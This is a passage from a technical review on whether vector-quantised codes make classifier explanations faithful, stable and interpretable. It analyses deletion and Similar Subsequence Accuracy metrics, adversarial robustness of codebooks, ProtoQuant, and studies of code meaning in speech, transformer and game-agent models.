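#### A fairer version of the test

Turbé and colleagues show how to test raw-signal classifiers under comparable conditions. During training they replace up to 80% of each recording with random noise, in blocks of one to seven steps, and use the same noise in the deletion test. Hahn and colleagues could do the same with 25-step blocks and hide a larger share of the codes.

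Even then, replacing a feature with a constant may not remove it cleanly. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) points out that the usual fill values can disturb other features, and that averaging over plausible replacements is more accurate but takes a lot of computation. Discrete codes would help here, because with a codebook of 512 each position has only 511 alternatives, while the alternatives to a segment of 25 voltages can't be listed in this way.

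Even a fair test would measure only what the classifier relies on. In *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) built eight synthetic datasets in which they knew where the pattern that separates the classes was. The correlation between deletion scores and success at locating that pattern ranged from −0.18 to 0.29, and the two measures often favoured opposite classes. The deletion scores could still be correct, since a network may need only the edge of a pattern. But an engineer can't take a high deletion score as evidence that the explanation has located the whole defect in a weld.

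### Similar Subsequence Accuracy

Hahn and colleagues also wanted to know whether the highlighted codes are typical of the class. Their measure, Similar Subsequence Accuracy (SSA), takes these steps:

1. Take a test recording and find the position of its most important code.
2. Copy the run of one, two or three codes that starts there.
3. Find every training recording with the same run at the same position.
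4. Count how many of them have the same label as the test recording.
5. Add up the counts for all test recordings of a class, divide the matching recordings by all the recordings found, and average the result over the classes.

Suppose the test set has two arrhythmia beats and the runs are two codes long. The first beat is 7, 31, 12, 7, and its most important code is in position 2, so the run is 31, 12. Ten training beats have that run in positions 2 and 3, and eight of them are arrhythmias. The second beat's run occurs in 90 training beats, of which 18 are arrhythmias. The score for the class is $(8 + 18)/(10 + 90) = 0.26$. This is lower than 0.5, the average of the two beats' shares (0.8 and 0.2), because common runs weigh much more than rare ones. If the normal class scored 0.94, the SSA would be 0.60.

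LIME had the highest average improvement over randomly chosen runs on all three datasets. Its best results came with the MLP on VQ-VAE codes for ECG and Welding, and with the MLP on DVAE codes for CNC. Hahn and colleagues stopped at three codes because longer runs have too few matches in the training data.

### What SSA measures

According to TMDT, SSA checks that highlighted patterns recur in the training data "rather than being spurious correlations". But a classifier learns a spurious correlation because it recurs in the training data. A version of SSA that scored single words regardless of position would give 0.99 to "Posting", the header word that the text classifier of Ribeiro and colleagues wrongly relied on.

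The classifier affects SSA only through the attributions, which determine where the run starts. The training labels determine everything else. A program could get an excellent SSA without running the classifier, by picking the position whose code was most typical of the class, while a faithful explanation of a classifier that relies on a weak clue would score poorly. SSA and deletion disagree in the CNC results, where LIME had the best SSA but its deletion scores on the five classifiers that take codes as input were 0.04, 0.03, 0.00, −0.02 and −0.02.

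The paper's text defines SSA by how often the run reappears in "correctly classified training instances of the same class", but its algorithm checks only the true label. If the classifier had recognised only six of the eight arrhythmias among the first beat's ten matches, the text would imply a share of 6/10 and the algorithm would give 8/10. The difference would be small for a classifier that fits its training data almost perfectly, but with a poorer fit the algorithm would still fully count patterns the classifier failed to use.

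The score also depends heavily on class frequency. If runs were unrelated to class, each class's score would equal its share of the training data, from 0.83 for normal beats to 0.01 for the rarest class. A run that occurs in 80% of the rarest class and 10% of all other beats would score only 0.07 for that class, because among 10,000 training beats it would occur in 80 beats of the rare class and 990 others. With two classes of equal size, the same run would score 0.89.

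Finally, SSA can't compare explanations across codes and raw signals, although Hahn and colleagues introduce it for that purpose. Step 3 needs exact matches, and two raw recordings almost never contain the same 25 voltages. But SSA takes only a position from the classifier, so one could find the most important 25-step segment for a raw-signal classifier, look up the code that the VQ-VAE assigns to it, and continue from step 2. Both classifiers would need the same codebook, since a finer codebook makes each run rarer and its matches more likely to share a class.

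## Whether predictions and explanations survive input changes and retraining

Two recordings of the same heartbeat are never identical, because the electrodes shift, the patient breathes and the amplifier adds noise. A classifier should still give both recordings the same class, and an explanation should highlight the same part of the beat. Codes could help, since the encoder assigns similar segments to the same code, but they would help less when the encoder's output is near the boundary between two codes, where a small change in the input can switch the code.

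### The distance to the next code

Suppose the encoder's output is $z$, the nearest code is $e_1$, and $e_2$ is some other code. The code switches where the two distances are equal, so the quantity to watch is $\|z - e_2\|^2 - \|z - e_1\|^2$. Moving $z$ by a distance $t$ in the direction from $e_1$ to $e_2$ lowers this quantity by $2t\|e_1 - e_2\|$, and no other direction lowers it faster. It therefore reaches zero at

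$$t = \frac{\|z - e_2\|^2 - \|z - e_1\|^2}{2\,\|e_1 - e_2\|}$$

In the two-code example, the encoder output was $(0.8, 0.1)$ and the codes were $(0, 0)$ and $(2, 0)$. The squared distances were 0.65 and 1.45, so the output is $(1.45 - 0.65)/(2 \times 2) = 0.2$ from the boundary between the two codes. In a larger codebook, the distance to the nearest boundary is the smallest of these values across all the codes other than the assigned one.

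If a change in the signal moves the encoder's output by less than 0.2, the classifier receives the same code, so its prediction and its saliency and Integrated Gradients scores stay exactly the same. LIME and RISE scores also stay the same if they are computed with the same random masks. With continuous features, by contrast, almost any change in the signal changes the scores slightly.

When the encoder's output crosses the boundary, the classifier's input jumps from $(0, 0)$ to $(2, 0)$, a distance of 2, although the output may have moved by only 0.21. Quantising therefore keeps the classifier's input constant within each region and makes it jump at the boundaries. Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, likewise point out that a small shift near the edge of a region can change an image's code. In the four-code example, replacing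 code 31 with code 7 at position 3 raised the probability of arrhythmia from 0.7 to 0.9.

A larger codebook has narrower regions and smaller jumps, so a very large one behaves much like a continuous model.

The 0.2 is a distance at the encoder's output, not in the signal. If the encoder magnifies small changes tenfold, a change of 0.02 in the signal can switch the code. A longer sequence of codes is also more likely to change. If noise switches each of eight codes independently with 5% probability, 34% of recordings will have at least one changed code.

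### Predictions when parts of the input are missing

In *EXCODER*, Hahn and colleagues measured how well each classifier performs when random parts of its input are removed. The scores are the deletion test's averages for random-order removal, so higher is better.

| Classifier | Input | CNC | ECG | Welding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | raw | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| MLP | VQ-VAE codes | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
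| MLP | DVAE codes | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| MLP | SAX letters | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| Transformer | raw | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| Transformer | VQ-VAE codes | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| Transformer | DVAE codes | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.65 |

Hahn and colleagues conclude that raw-signal classifiers are more robust on CNC and that codes do as well or better on the other two datasets. On CNC, the advantage is limited to the MLP and TimesNet (0.63), while the raw-signal Transformer did no better than always predicting "normal". The MLP's lead over the two learned codebooks is also uncertain, because the codebooks' scores varied by 0.06 to 0.07 between training runs. Its lead over SAX is more certain, because the SAX score varied by only 0.01.

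However, this test doesn't involve the boundaries between codes, because Hahn and colleagues tested the classifiers on codes by replacing codes with the "unknown" token after the encoder had chosen them. The encoder never received a damaged signal. The results show how well a classifier performs when codes are missing, as some were during its training. To test whether codes absorb noise, one would have to add noise to the recording before encoding it, then compare the classifier's results with those of a raw-signal classifier given the same noisy recording.

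### Predictions under attack

An adversarial attack is a harsher test because the attacker looks for a small change to the input that makes the classifier wrong. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every input value by a fixed amount $\epsilon$ in whichever direction increases the classifier's loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is usually more effective because it takes many smaller steps, while still keeping the total change to each value within $\epsilon$.

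Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic (2026), in *Vector Quantized Information Bottleneck Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks on Modulation Classifiers*, applied both attacks to classifiers that identify how a radio signal encodes its data. Each signal has 1,024 time steps in two channels and belongs to one of six types. One classifier was an ordinary network. The other had the same layers plus a 128-entry codebook in the middle, which reduced each signal to 64 codes, or $64 \times 7 = 448$ bits, compared with 65,536 for the original signal.

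The codebook lowered accuracy on clean signals only slightly, from 100% to 99.47%. Under a PGD attack with $\epsilon = 0.1$, accuracy was about 90% with the codebook and about 33% without it. For very small attacks, the classifier without the codebook was slightly more accurate.

Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic also tried cleaning attacked signals by passing them through an autoencoder and giving the reconstructions to the ordinary classifier. Accuracy stayed above 95% for small to medium attacks with a VQ-VAE, but with a continuous VAE it fell to 84% under FGSM and 54% under PGD at $\epsilon = 0.1$.

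These are large differences between closely matched designs, and they are the best evidence that a codebook can protect predictions. But flat regions can't be the whole explanation, because this quantiser draws a code at random, with probability proportional to $e^{-\|z - e_k\|^2}$, instead of always picking the nearest one. In the two-code example, it would choose $(0, 0)$ 69% of the time and $(2, 0)$ 31% of the time. These probabilities change smoothly as the encoder's output moves, so no region is completely flat. The training also included a term that pushed the codes towards equal use. The randomness, this extra term and the codebook itself may all have contributed to the differences.

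Randomness is a particular problem for explanations because the same signal can produce different codes each time, so attributions could change even when the input has not.

#### Attacks that take the codebook into account

The results also depend on what the attacker knows. When the VQ-VAE was used as a cleaning step, the attack followed only the ordinary classifier's gradient, as it had in an earlier study, *A look at adversarial attacks on radio waveforms from discrete latent space* (Garuso, Kokalj-Filipovic and Kaasaragadda, 2025). An attacker who knew about the VQ-VAE could look for changes that survive it. Even without that knowledge, PGD made every signal type but one unrecoverable at $\epsilon = 0.3$. That is an extreme case, as the signals' standard deviation was only 0.25, and Garuso and colleagues call an attack of that strength unreasonable and easy to detect.

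The attack on the classifier with a built-in codebook used that classifier's own weights, but the gradient had to pass through the random choice of code. Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic don't explain how their attack handled this step. If the gradient was mostly noise there, the attack may have failed because it changed inputs in the wrong direction, a problem known as obfuscated gradients, rather than because the classifier was hard to fool.

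*Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers* (Loughzali, Vaida and colleagues, 2026) tests defences for the codes of X-rays, retinal photographs and images of skin lesions. It measures performance by AUC, the probability that the classifier gives a diseased image a higher score than a healthy one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and an AUC of 0 means the healthy image always gets the higher score.

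Retraining the encoder, the decoder or both seemed to work as a defence, with AUCs between 0.858 and 0.996. But when the attack used a straight-through gradient to get past the codebook, the AUCs fell to about 0 for every tokenizer with a learned codebook. (A tokenizer is the encoder and codebook that turn an image into codes.) Another defence, similar to the radio classifier's quantiser, adds noise at the codebook step and takes a majority vote over repeated draws. It kept most of the AUC under attacks that didn't use the labels, but lost all of it under an attack that did. This doesn't refute the radio classifier's result, because that classifier was trained with its randomness from the start, which may make it more robust. Repeating the PGD attack with a straight-through gradient, averaged over many random draws, would largely settle whether the result holds.

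Bhagwatkar and colleagues attacked classifiers of ordinary photographs using a straight-through gradient, and the codes gave almost no protection. One of the classifiers receives 128 codes per image from a codebook of 8,192. On a set of ten easy classes, its accuracy was 93.6% on clean images, 2.6% when the attack could change each pixel by up to 2 of 255 brightness levels, and 0% at 4 levels. The accuracy of a classifier built on a different tokenizer fell from 99.2% to 0% at 2 levels.

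This doesn't make codes worse than pixels, because Loughzali and colleagues drove the AUC of their ordinary image classifiers to 0 at every attack strength by attacking them directly. On images, classifiers using either kind of input fail against an attacker who takes the codebook into account. The radio study suggests that codes do better against weaker attackers. When Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic tried codebooks of 64 to 256 entries, those with at least 128 generally gave higher accuracy and better protection, so a smaller codebook doesn't necessarily filter out more of an attack.

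### Changed codes and unchanged predictions

In practice, nearly all the codes can change without affecting the prediction, even though the flat regions suggest that a prediction is safe only while the codes stay the same.

Loughzali and colleagues showed this with two versions of an attack that pushes the encoder's outputs across the boundaries. One version stops pushing an output once its code has changed, while the other continues pushing it. The table gives the results for a classifier that receives the vectors of the codes from MedITok, a tokenizer trained on medical images.

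| Attack | Codes changed | Average movement of the encoder's output | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0 | 0.919 |
| Stops after crossing | 99.3% | 21.6 | 0.868 |
| Keeps pushing | 98.6% | 50.2 | 0.239 |

Both attacks changed almost every code, but only the one that kept perturbing the input did serious damage. The other probably did less because neighbouring codes in a large codebook have similar vectors, so replacing a code with its neighbour changes little. The two codes in the worked example are far apart, which makes every switch look like a large change.

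Random noise also changed many codes but few correct answers. Loughzali and colleagues connected MedITok to LLaVA-Med, a model that answers questions about medical images, and asked it to identify the type of image or the body part shown. Noise at three strengths changed about 28%, 55% and 75% of the codes, yet 98–99% of the previously correct answers stayed correct. The questions were easy, and the test used only 20 images per dataset. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that, on photographs, even failed attacks at 4 brightness levels changed an average of 125 or 126 of the 128 codes.

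This is reassuring for predictions but worrying for explanations. Suppose a cardiologist learns that code 31 in position 2 was the main evidence for an arrhythmia. After a little noise is added to the input, position 2 might have code 208 instead, which has almost the same vector and effect on the classifier. The attribution to position 2 could stay the same, but a cardiologist who had learned what code 31 looks like would have to recognise that code 208 means nearly the same thing. None of these attack studies computed attributions, so it isn't known how often this happens.

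Similarly, in the 2025 study of radio signals, the 2FSK signal type was very resistant to misclassification, although strong attacks moved it to many codes that it normally never used. Garuso and colleagues suggest that a codebook shared by all signal types contains many entries that a simple type doesn't need, and that an attack can push the signal towards them. An explanation of a correct prediction under such an attack might name codes that an engineer had never seen with 2FSK.

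The encoder can learn to make better use of the flat regions. Bhagwatkar and colleagues trained the encoder to keep its outputs for attacked images close to those for the clean originals, without changing the codebook or the classifier. In all but one of the settings they tested, the attack on the encoder then changed no codes on average. For the classifier whose accuracy had fallen to 2.6%, one version of this training raised accuracy under the stronger, label-aware attack to 69.0%, but lowered accuracy on clean images from 93.6% to 89.6%. If the codes don't change, neither do the explanations, so this training should also stabilise attributions, although nobody has checked.

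### Explanations when the rest of the image changes

The most direct measurements of explanation stability come from *ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues, 2026), which presents an image classifier whose explanations are part of the model. This prototypical-parts classifier justifies a prediction by showing that parts of an image resemble parts of training images. A known weakness of earlier models of this kind is that changing an image in one place can alter which prototypes respond to another place.

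ProtoQuant uses a backbone, a large network already trained on images, and keeps its weights frozen. The backbone turns an image into a grid of feature vectors. Janusz and colleagues learn a codebook for these vectors by moving each code towards the vectors assigned to it, as in a VQ-VAE but without a decoder. As a rule of thumb, they use ten codes per class, or 2,000 for a dataset with 200 bird species.

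To classify an image, the model compares each feature vector $z_{ij}$ with every code $c_m$ by the cosine of the angle between them, and a softmax turns the results into weights:

$$p_{ij}(m) = \frac{\exp(\alpha \cos(z_{ij}, c_m))}{\sum_{m'} \exp(\alpha \cos(z_{ij}, c_{m'}))}$$

The presence score $s_m$ of a code is its highest weight anywhere in the image. The score of class $k$ is then

$$\hat{y}_k = \sum_m W_{km}\, s_m$$

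where no weight $W_{km}$ is negative. Because this last step is a simple sum, $W_{km} s_m$ is exactly what code $m$ contributes to the class score, and there is no need for LIME or Integrated Gradients. The model can also show where in the image the code's weight was highest.

#### The Spatial Misalignment benchmark

The Spatial Misalignment benchmark tests whether such an explanation depends mainly on the region it highlights, by making adversarial changes to the image only outside that region. If the explanation does depend on that region, little should change. In the table, lower is better for every metric except accuracy after the attack. Activation change is the relative drop in the prototype's similarity score, location change is how far the highlighted region moves, and rank change is the number of prototypes from other classes that overtake the original one. All three models use vision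 transformer backbones.

| Model | Activation change | Location change | Rank change | Accuracy after (%) | Accuracy change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoQuant | 0.07 | 20.30 | 0.23 | 84.86 | 0.35 |
| ProtoViT | 2.92 | 21.68 | 1.28 | 82.80 | 2.60 |
| InfoDisent | 0.11 | 0.37 | 13.66 | 67.21 | 16.45 |

ProtoQuant's predictions and its ranking of prototypes barely changed. On ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional backbone, it lost 1.73 points of accuracy, while the four other convolutional models lost between 4.8 and 8.2. However, the highlighted region moved about as far as ProtoViT's. Janusz and colleagues attribute this to inaccurate methods for drawing the region, but the explanation is still unstable for a user who sees the highlight move to another part of the bird, even if the internal scores barely change.

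#### How much of the stability comes from the codebook

ProtoQuant assigns each vector to its nearest code when training the codebook, but its classifier uses the softmax weights, which change continuously with the image. A vector halfway between two codes activates both. The model therefore has no flat regions between codes that could explain its stability.

The softmax is far from a hard choice of one code, although Janusz and colleagues call it sharp. They set $\alpha$ to 0.1 and write that smaller values make the competition between codes sharper. That fits dividing the cosines by $\alpha$, but their formula multiplies them. With division, a code with a cosine of 0.9 would get about 35% of the weight if the other 1,999 codes all had cosines of 0.2. With multiplication, no code could get more than 1.22 times the weight of another at the same position. The scores would then be nearly flat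 for every image, so a small activation change would be almost automatic.

The frozen backbone is another possible cause. ProtoViT adjusts its backbone to the task, which may make it more sensitive to the background. Janusz and colleagues suggest that their method preserves the pretrained backbone's ability to filter out background noise. But freezing alone can't be sufficient, because InfoDisent also freezes its backbone and still lost 16.45 points. A better comparison would keep the same frozen backbone and final layer, and vary only whether the model uses a softmax over codes, a hard choice of one code, or no codebook.

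#### Accuracy and meaning

ProtoQuant loses some accuracy compared with the ordinary classifier on the same backbone. On ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, accuracy fell by 3.0 points with ResNet-50 (from 80.85% to 77.86%), 1.3 with ConvNeXt-Large and 0.6 with ViT-B/16. On the bird dataset, it fell by 0.8 points with ConvNeXt-Tiny and did not fall with DeiT-Small, the smaller of the two vision transformers.

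Shortening the explanations reduced accuracy further. The ConvNeXt-Tiny version scored 87.76% on birds with its full codebook, but 67.21% when each class could use only its ten most heavily weighted codes. Further training after removing the other codes raised accuracy to 86.07%. The benchmark results come from a model with 87.92% accuracy before the attack, so they probably describe the version with long explanations.

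The codes are only moderately consistent in what they represent, so a code can respond very steadily to a mixture of parts. Purity is the fraction of a code's ten most similar image patches that show the same annotated part, such as a wing. ProtoQuant scored 0.47, so fewer than half of the patches for a typical code shared a part. ProtoPNet, the original prototypical-parts model, scored 0.46. PIP-Net reached 0.93 with an adjusted backbone and a finer grid, but only 0.34 with the same coarse grid as ProtoQuant. ProtoQuant did better on FunnyBirds, a benchmark of synthetic birds with removable parts, where its overall explanation score was 0.73, compared with 0.68 for InfoDisent and 0.48 for ProtoPNet.

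### Retraining the classifier

Training a neural network involves random choices, such as the starting weights, so two training runs can produce equally accurate classifiers that base their decisions on different features. Hahn and colleagues used cosine similarity to compare each method's attributions across the five training runs of each classifier. LIME was the most consistent, closely followed by RISE. Saliency maps and Integrated Gradients varied more.

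This only ranks the explanation methods. The experiment doesn't support the claim that codes make explanations more stable across training runs, because the discussion of the results never compares classifiers trained on codes with classifiers trained on raw signals.

Some of RISE's consistency may also come from using cosine similarity to measure it. In the four-code example, the RISE scores were 0.300, 0.350, 0.275 and 0.250. Suppose a retrained classifier gave the same scores in reverse order. The most important code would move from position 2 to position 3, yet the cosine similarity would be 0.98 because all RISE scores share a large positive offset. Reversing the Integrated Gradients scores gives −0.18. LIME doesn't have this offset, so its consistency is more convincing. It probably averages out details that differ between training runs because it uses many altered inputs, whereas a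 gradient depends on the slope at a single point.

Integrated Gradients scores for codes have an extra source of variation because they depend on where each training run places the "unknown" token. In the four-code example, the attributions for the two placements have a cosine similarity of only 0.40.

### Retraining the codebook

Hahn and colleagues describe using five seeds for the classifiers but don't mention retraining the autoencoders, so the five classifiers in each group probably shared one codebook. If so, the test covered only the second half of the model, from codes to prediction. It would also have favoured codes in any comparison with raw signals, because a raw-signal classifier relearns all its features in every run, while a classifier on codes reuses the same encoder.

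Retraining the codebook causes a more basic problem because the new codes don't correspond to the old ones. The training loss doesn't depend on how the codes are numbered. If codes 31 and 207 swapped numbers, every segment would still get the same vector and the same reconstruction. A codebook of 512 entries has more than $10^{1166}$ equally good numberings, and the random initialisation determines which one training produces.

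Comparing the vectors doesn't solve this either. If the encoder's outputs and the codes all rotate together, the distances between them stay the same, so each output is still assigned the same code. A decoder that undoes the rotation produces the same signal. Two codebooks can therefore describe every heartbeat identically even though no vector in one resembles any vector in the other.

Both of those differences are harmless, because one can match codes by the segments they cover, running both encoders on the same recordings and counting how often each old code coincides with each new one. But the new codebook may also divide the segments differently. For example, with two codes for four spikes of heights 1, 2, 3 and 4, one training run might group the spikes as 1–2 and 3–4, and another as 1 and 2–4. The best matching pairs the two codes for low spikes and the two for high spikes, but the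 spike of height 2 has still moved from low to high. Renumbering the codes cannot fix that, and both codebooks may reconstruct the signal almost equally well.

Attributions to positions are easier to compare, provided that each code covers a fixed stretch of signal. If position 2 covers steps 26 to 50 in both models, its scores can be compared using the same cosine similarity, whatever the codes are called. To test whether the pattern is also the same, one could take the most important code from each model, collect the training segments assigned to each, and measure the overlap between the two sets. This test would require retraining the autoencoder as well as the classifier. Janusz and colleagues trained ProtoQuant with three seeds and found that accuracy varied by only 0.1 to 0.3 points, but they report no such comparison of the codes.

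If cardiologists at a hospital have worked out that code 31 is usually a widened QRS complex, that knowledge applies only to one codebook. After retraining, they would have to match the codes again and check for segments that had changed groups. Freezing the codebook and retraining only the classifier avoids this work, but then the codebook can't adapt to new equipment or patients. SAX doesn't have this problem because its letters come from a fixed formula, so "c" always means the same range of averages. Sparse autoencoders, which describe a network's activations with a learned dictionary of features, have the same problem as learned codebooks because their features can also change between training runs.

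## Whether a single code has a single meaning

A cardiologist who reads that code 31 led to an arrhythmia prediction still has to find out what the code stands for. This is easiest if every segment with that code shows the same pattern and that pattern always gets the same code. Otherwise the cardiologist has to learn several meanings for one code, or dozens of codes for one pattern. The earliest evidence comes from speech, where linguists already have a list of patterns to compare the codes with.

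### Speech codes and phonemes

Van den Oord and colleagues trained a VQ-VAE with 128 codes on speech, without any information about phonemes. Each code covered 40 milliseconds of sound. They then labelled each code with whichever of 41 phonemes it most often coincided with, and used these labels to identify the phonemes in recordings. For example, a code that coincided with "s" 60 times, "z" 30 times and silence 10 times would be labelled "s", which would be right 60% of the time. Over all the codes, the labels were right 49.3% of the time. Always guessing the most common phoneme would have been right 7.2% of the time.

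The codes contain a lot of phonetic information, but looking up a code in this dictionary would give the wrong phoneme about half the time. Some of these errors are unavoidable, because the phoneme can change within the 40 milliseconds that a code covers. Van den Oord and colleagues point out that the meaning of a code may depend on the codes before it, so a dictionary of short code sequences could be more accurate, though it would be much longer.

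A larger codebook gave more accurate phoneme labels in *Unsupervised speech representation learning using WaveNet autoencoders* (2019). With 32,768 codes, the labels were right 64.5% of the time, against 16% for always guessing silence. The researchers tested the labels on different recordings from those used to assign them. Otherwise, a codebook that gave every moment of speech its own code would get a perfect score. But 32,768 codes for 41 phonemes is about 800 codes per phoneme, too many for anyone to learn. Someone would have to group them first, which requires the phoneme labels that the VQ-VAE was meant to make unnecessary.

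Two later studies found the same mixture of specialised codes and redundancy. *A Comparison of Discrete Latent Variable Models for Speech Representation Learning* (2020) examined codes from vq-wav2vec, a model that learns by predicting upcoming sound instead of rebuilding the signal. Many codes specialised in particular phonemes, especially vowels, and many others coincided with silence. In *Towards unsupervised phone and word segmentation using self-supervised vector-quantized neural networks* (2020), both "s" sounds in the phrase "just in the last" contain the same code, but neighbouring moments often have different codes, even within one phoneme. The study therefore merges neighbouring codes into longer segments in a second step.

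Cardiologists could run the same test on heartbeats by marking the P wave, QRS complex and T wave in a set of recordings. The accuracy of the best label for each code would show how far a person could trust a dictionary of codes.

### Codes inside a language model

Speech has no agreed set of true codes, since a phoneme sounds different at its start than at its end. Tamkin and colleagues avoided this problem by generating data from a process whose hidden states they knew.

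They did not use an autoencoder. They took a trained transformer, inserted codebooks into its layers and continued training it on its original task. Each codebook compares the layer's output vector $a$ with every code $c_i$ by the cosine of the angle between them. It then replaces $a$ with the sum of the $k$ most similar codes:

$$a \;\rightarrow\; \sum_{i \in S} c_i, \qquad S = \text{the } k \text{ codes with the highest } \frac{a \cdot c_i}{\|a\|\,\|c_i\|}$$

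Suppose the layer outputs $(0.9, 0.5)$ and the codebook contains $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(-1, 0)$. The output's cosines with these codes are about 0.87, 0.49 and −0.87. With $k = 1$, the next part of the network receives the closest code, $(1, 0)$. With $k = 2$, it receives the sum of the two closest, $(1, 1)$. The original values 0.9 and 0.5 are lost in both cases. A single choice from 10,000 codes carries at most 14 bits, and eight choices carry at most 91 bits, whereas an ordinary vector of 1,024 numbers at 16 bits each takes up 16,384 bits.

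#### The finite-state machine

The data came from a finite-state machine, a system that moves between a fixed number of states according to fixed rules. This one had 100 states, numbered 00 to 99. Each state had ten permitted successors, and the machine moved to one of them at random. The transformer received only a string of digits, so a path through states 18, 00 and 39 became 1, 8, 0, 0, 3, 9. To predict the next digit well, the transformer had to infer the machine's current state.

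Tamkin and colleagues looked for codes that were active on one particular state, and found many of these "state codes" in the last three of the network's four MLP layers. Code 2543 in one of these layers, for example, was active on the 0 of state 40. Other codes stood for a state plus the first digit of the next one. The machine allowed 686 such combinations, but each MLP layer had only 128 neurons, too few to give each combination its own.

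To compare codes with neurons, they treated each state code as a detector for its state and measured its precision, the share of its activations that occurred in that state. For each state, they then searched for the neuron that detected it most precisely while finding the same share of its occurrences as the code did. The codes averaged 97.1% precision, and the best neurons averaged 70.5%.

This is strong evidence that a code can have a single meaning, but not that a typical code does, because the average covers only codes that Tamkin and colleagues had already identified as state codes. They also found codes shared by several states, codes active on all states with the same first digit, and codes with no discernible pattern.

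States shared codes more often in the later layers. Those that shared a code usually had similar probabilities for the next digit, so these codes seem to represent what comes next more than the current state. A codebook trained on a task may group inputs that have the same answer, even if they look different. Training a VQ-VAE only for reconstruction does not encourage this grouping.

#### The cost of one code at a time

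The network with the readable state codes was much worse at its task. The table shows how often each network moved to a permitted state when generating sequences. Choosing states at random would lead to a permitted state 10% of the time.

| Layers with codebooks | Codes chosen per codebook ($k$) | Valid transitions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 96.77% |
| Attention only | 1 | 96.39% |
| Attention and MLP | 1 | 63.65% |
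| Attention and MLP | 4 | 76.32% |
| Attention and MLP | 16 | 91.53% |
| Attention and MLP | 128 | 95.82% |

The precision of 97.1% was measured in the network with 63.65% valid transitions. Choosing more codes restored most of the performance, but a person would then have to interpret up to 128 codes from every codebook at every digit. Using codebooks only in the attention layers barely reduced performance, but the state codes were in the MLP layers.

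Part of the loss may come from different combinations of state and digit sharing a code. There are 686 combinations, but only 247 of the 10,000 codes in the last MLP codebook were used, so some combinations must have had the same code. Starting with fewer codes lowered accuracy, so the unused codes apparently help during training.

Accuracy fell less on ordinary text, but the drop was still noticeable. A language model with 410 million parameters, fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles, predicted the next token (a word or part of a word) correctly 50.52% of the time. With eight codes per attention head, its accuracy was 46.68%, about the same as that of an ordinary model with 160 million parameters (46.75%).

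### Swapping one code for another

A code that is active only in state 40 might still have no effect on the network's output. To test this, Tamkin and colleagues replaced the codes for the current state with those for another state and let the network compute the rest as usual. If the machine is in state 40 and the network receives the codes for state 18, it should predict the successors of state 18.

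Averaged over 500 random transitions, swapping the codes in the MLP layers moved the predictions most of the way to those for the new state. With the codes for a state plus a digit, the predictions became almost identical to the new state's. These codes therefore have the effect their labels imply, which correlation alone could not have shown. The experiment also successfully applies the kind of swap that Roy proposed for VQ-VAEs.

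However, swapping the code in only one MLP layer had a much smaller effect. The network stores the state in several layers, so no single code is fully responsible for the prediction. A deletion test on one of these codes could make it look unimportant even though its label is correct.

Codes for topics in ordinary text also had causal effects. With a model trained on children's stories, none of the stories it generated mentioned flowers until Tamkin and colleagues activated eight flower codes, after which 90% did. In the Wikipedia model, the share of texts about football rose from 7.5% to 47.5% when they activated 18 football codes across eight codebooks. When they instead replaced all eight active codes in each of these codebooks with copies of a single football code, the share rose to 95%. They identified the topics by searching for words such as "goal" and "stadium", so these figures don't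 measure whether the texts made sense. The experiments also show that a topic is spread over many codes.

Even a code with a clear meaning may be active where a person would not expect it. One code for fighting was active on the word "the" but not on the neighbouring word "quarrel". Tamkin and colleagues suspect that the network stores information at the positions of nearby words and retrieves it later through attention. A heartbeat classifier that mixes information between positions before its codebook could do the same, so the code for an abnormal spike might appear in the segment next to the spike.

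### The codes of a game-playing agent

Eaton and colleagues looked for meaning in the codes of IRIS, an agent that learns to predict what will happen next in its environment and uses these predictions to choose its actions. IRIS describes each image with codes from a codebook of 512. As with a VQ-VAE classifier, a network learned these codes by reconstructing its input. The agent played Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, in which it collects resources such as wood and stone.

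Eaton and colleagues started with Grad-CAM, a method that uses gradients to draw a heatmap of the important parts of an image. They made a heatmap for each code in each image, masking the other codes, and cropped the image to the highlighted regions. They gave the crops to the image classifier ResNet50 and used the vector from its last hidden layer to describe each crop. A code's consistency was the average cosine similarity between its crops' vectors and the mean of those vectors. As a baseline, they computed the same score for randomly chosen crops.

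Most codes scored barely higher than the random crops, and most had crops with no common theme. A few were consistent, with some exceptions. Code 46 usually corresponded to the numbers in the agent's inventory, and others to stone, grass or water. Eaton and colleagues conclude that vector quantisation alone is not enough to make a model interpretable.

#### Weak points of the measurement

About 90% of the heatmaps contained only zeros, and Eaton and colleagues discarded them. The remaining 205,231 covered 477 of the codes. The result therefore describes each code only when Grad-CAM produced a usable heatmap, and those cases may not be representative. The empty heatmaps might also mean that Grad-CAM is a poor tool for this network. For example, it normally sets negative influence to zero, so a code with only negative influence would get an empty heatmap.

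The consistency score also has problems. ResNet50 was trained on photographs and may not distinguish small pieces of simple game graphics well. The values in its last hidden layer are also never negative, so even unrelated crops can have a high cosine similarity, as unrelated attributions can. This leaves less room for a consistent code to score above the baseline.

A code with two clear meanings would also score poorly. Suppose half of its crops show water and have the vector $(1, 0)$, while the other half show stone and have the vector $(0, 1)$. The mean is $(0.5, 0.5)$, and every crop has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with it. A person could learn those two meanings, but the score can't distinguish such a code from one with no clear meaning. Some codes may have scored poorly for this reason, since Eaton and colleagues found that some had several separate clusters of crops.

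The crops are better evidence than the scores, because anyone can see, without relying on ResNet50, that most codes lack a common theme. But the crops still depend on Grad-CAM having highlighted the right regions. A more direct test would be to swap a code, decode the image again and see what changed.

#### Why the codes might lack meaning

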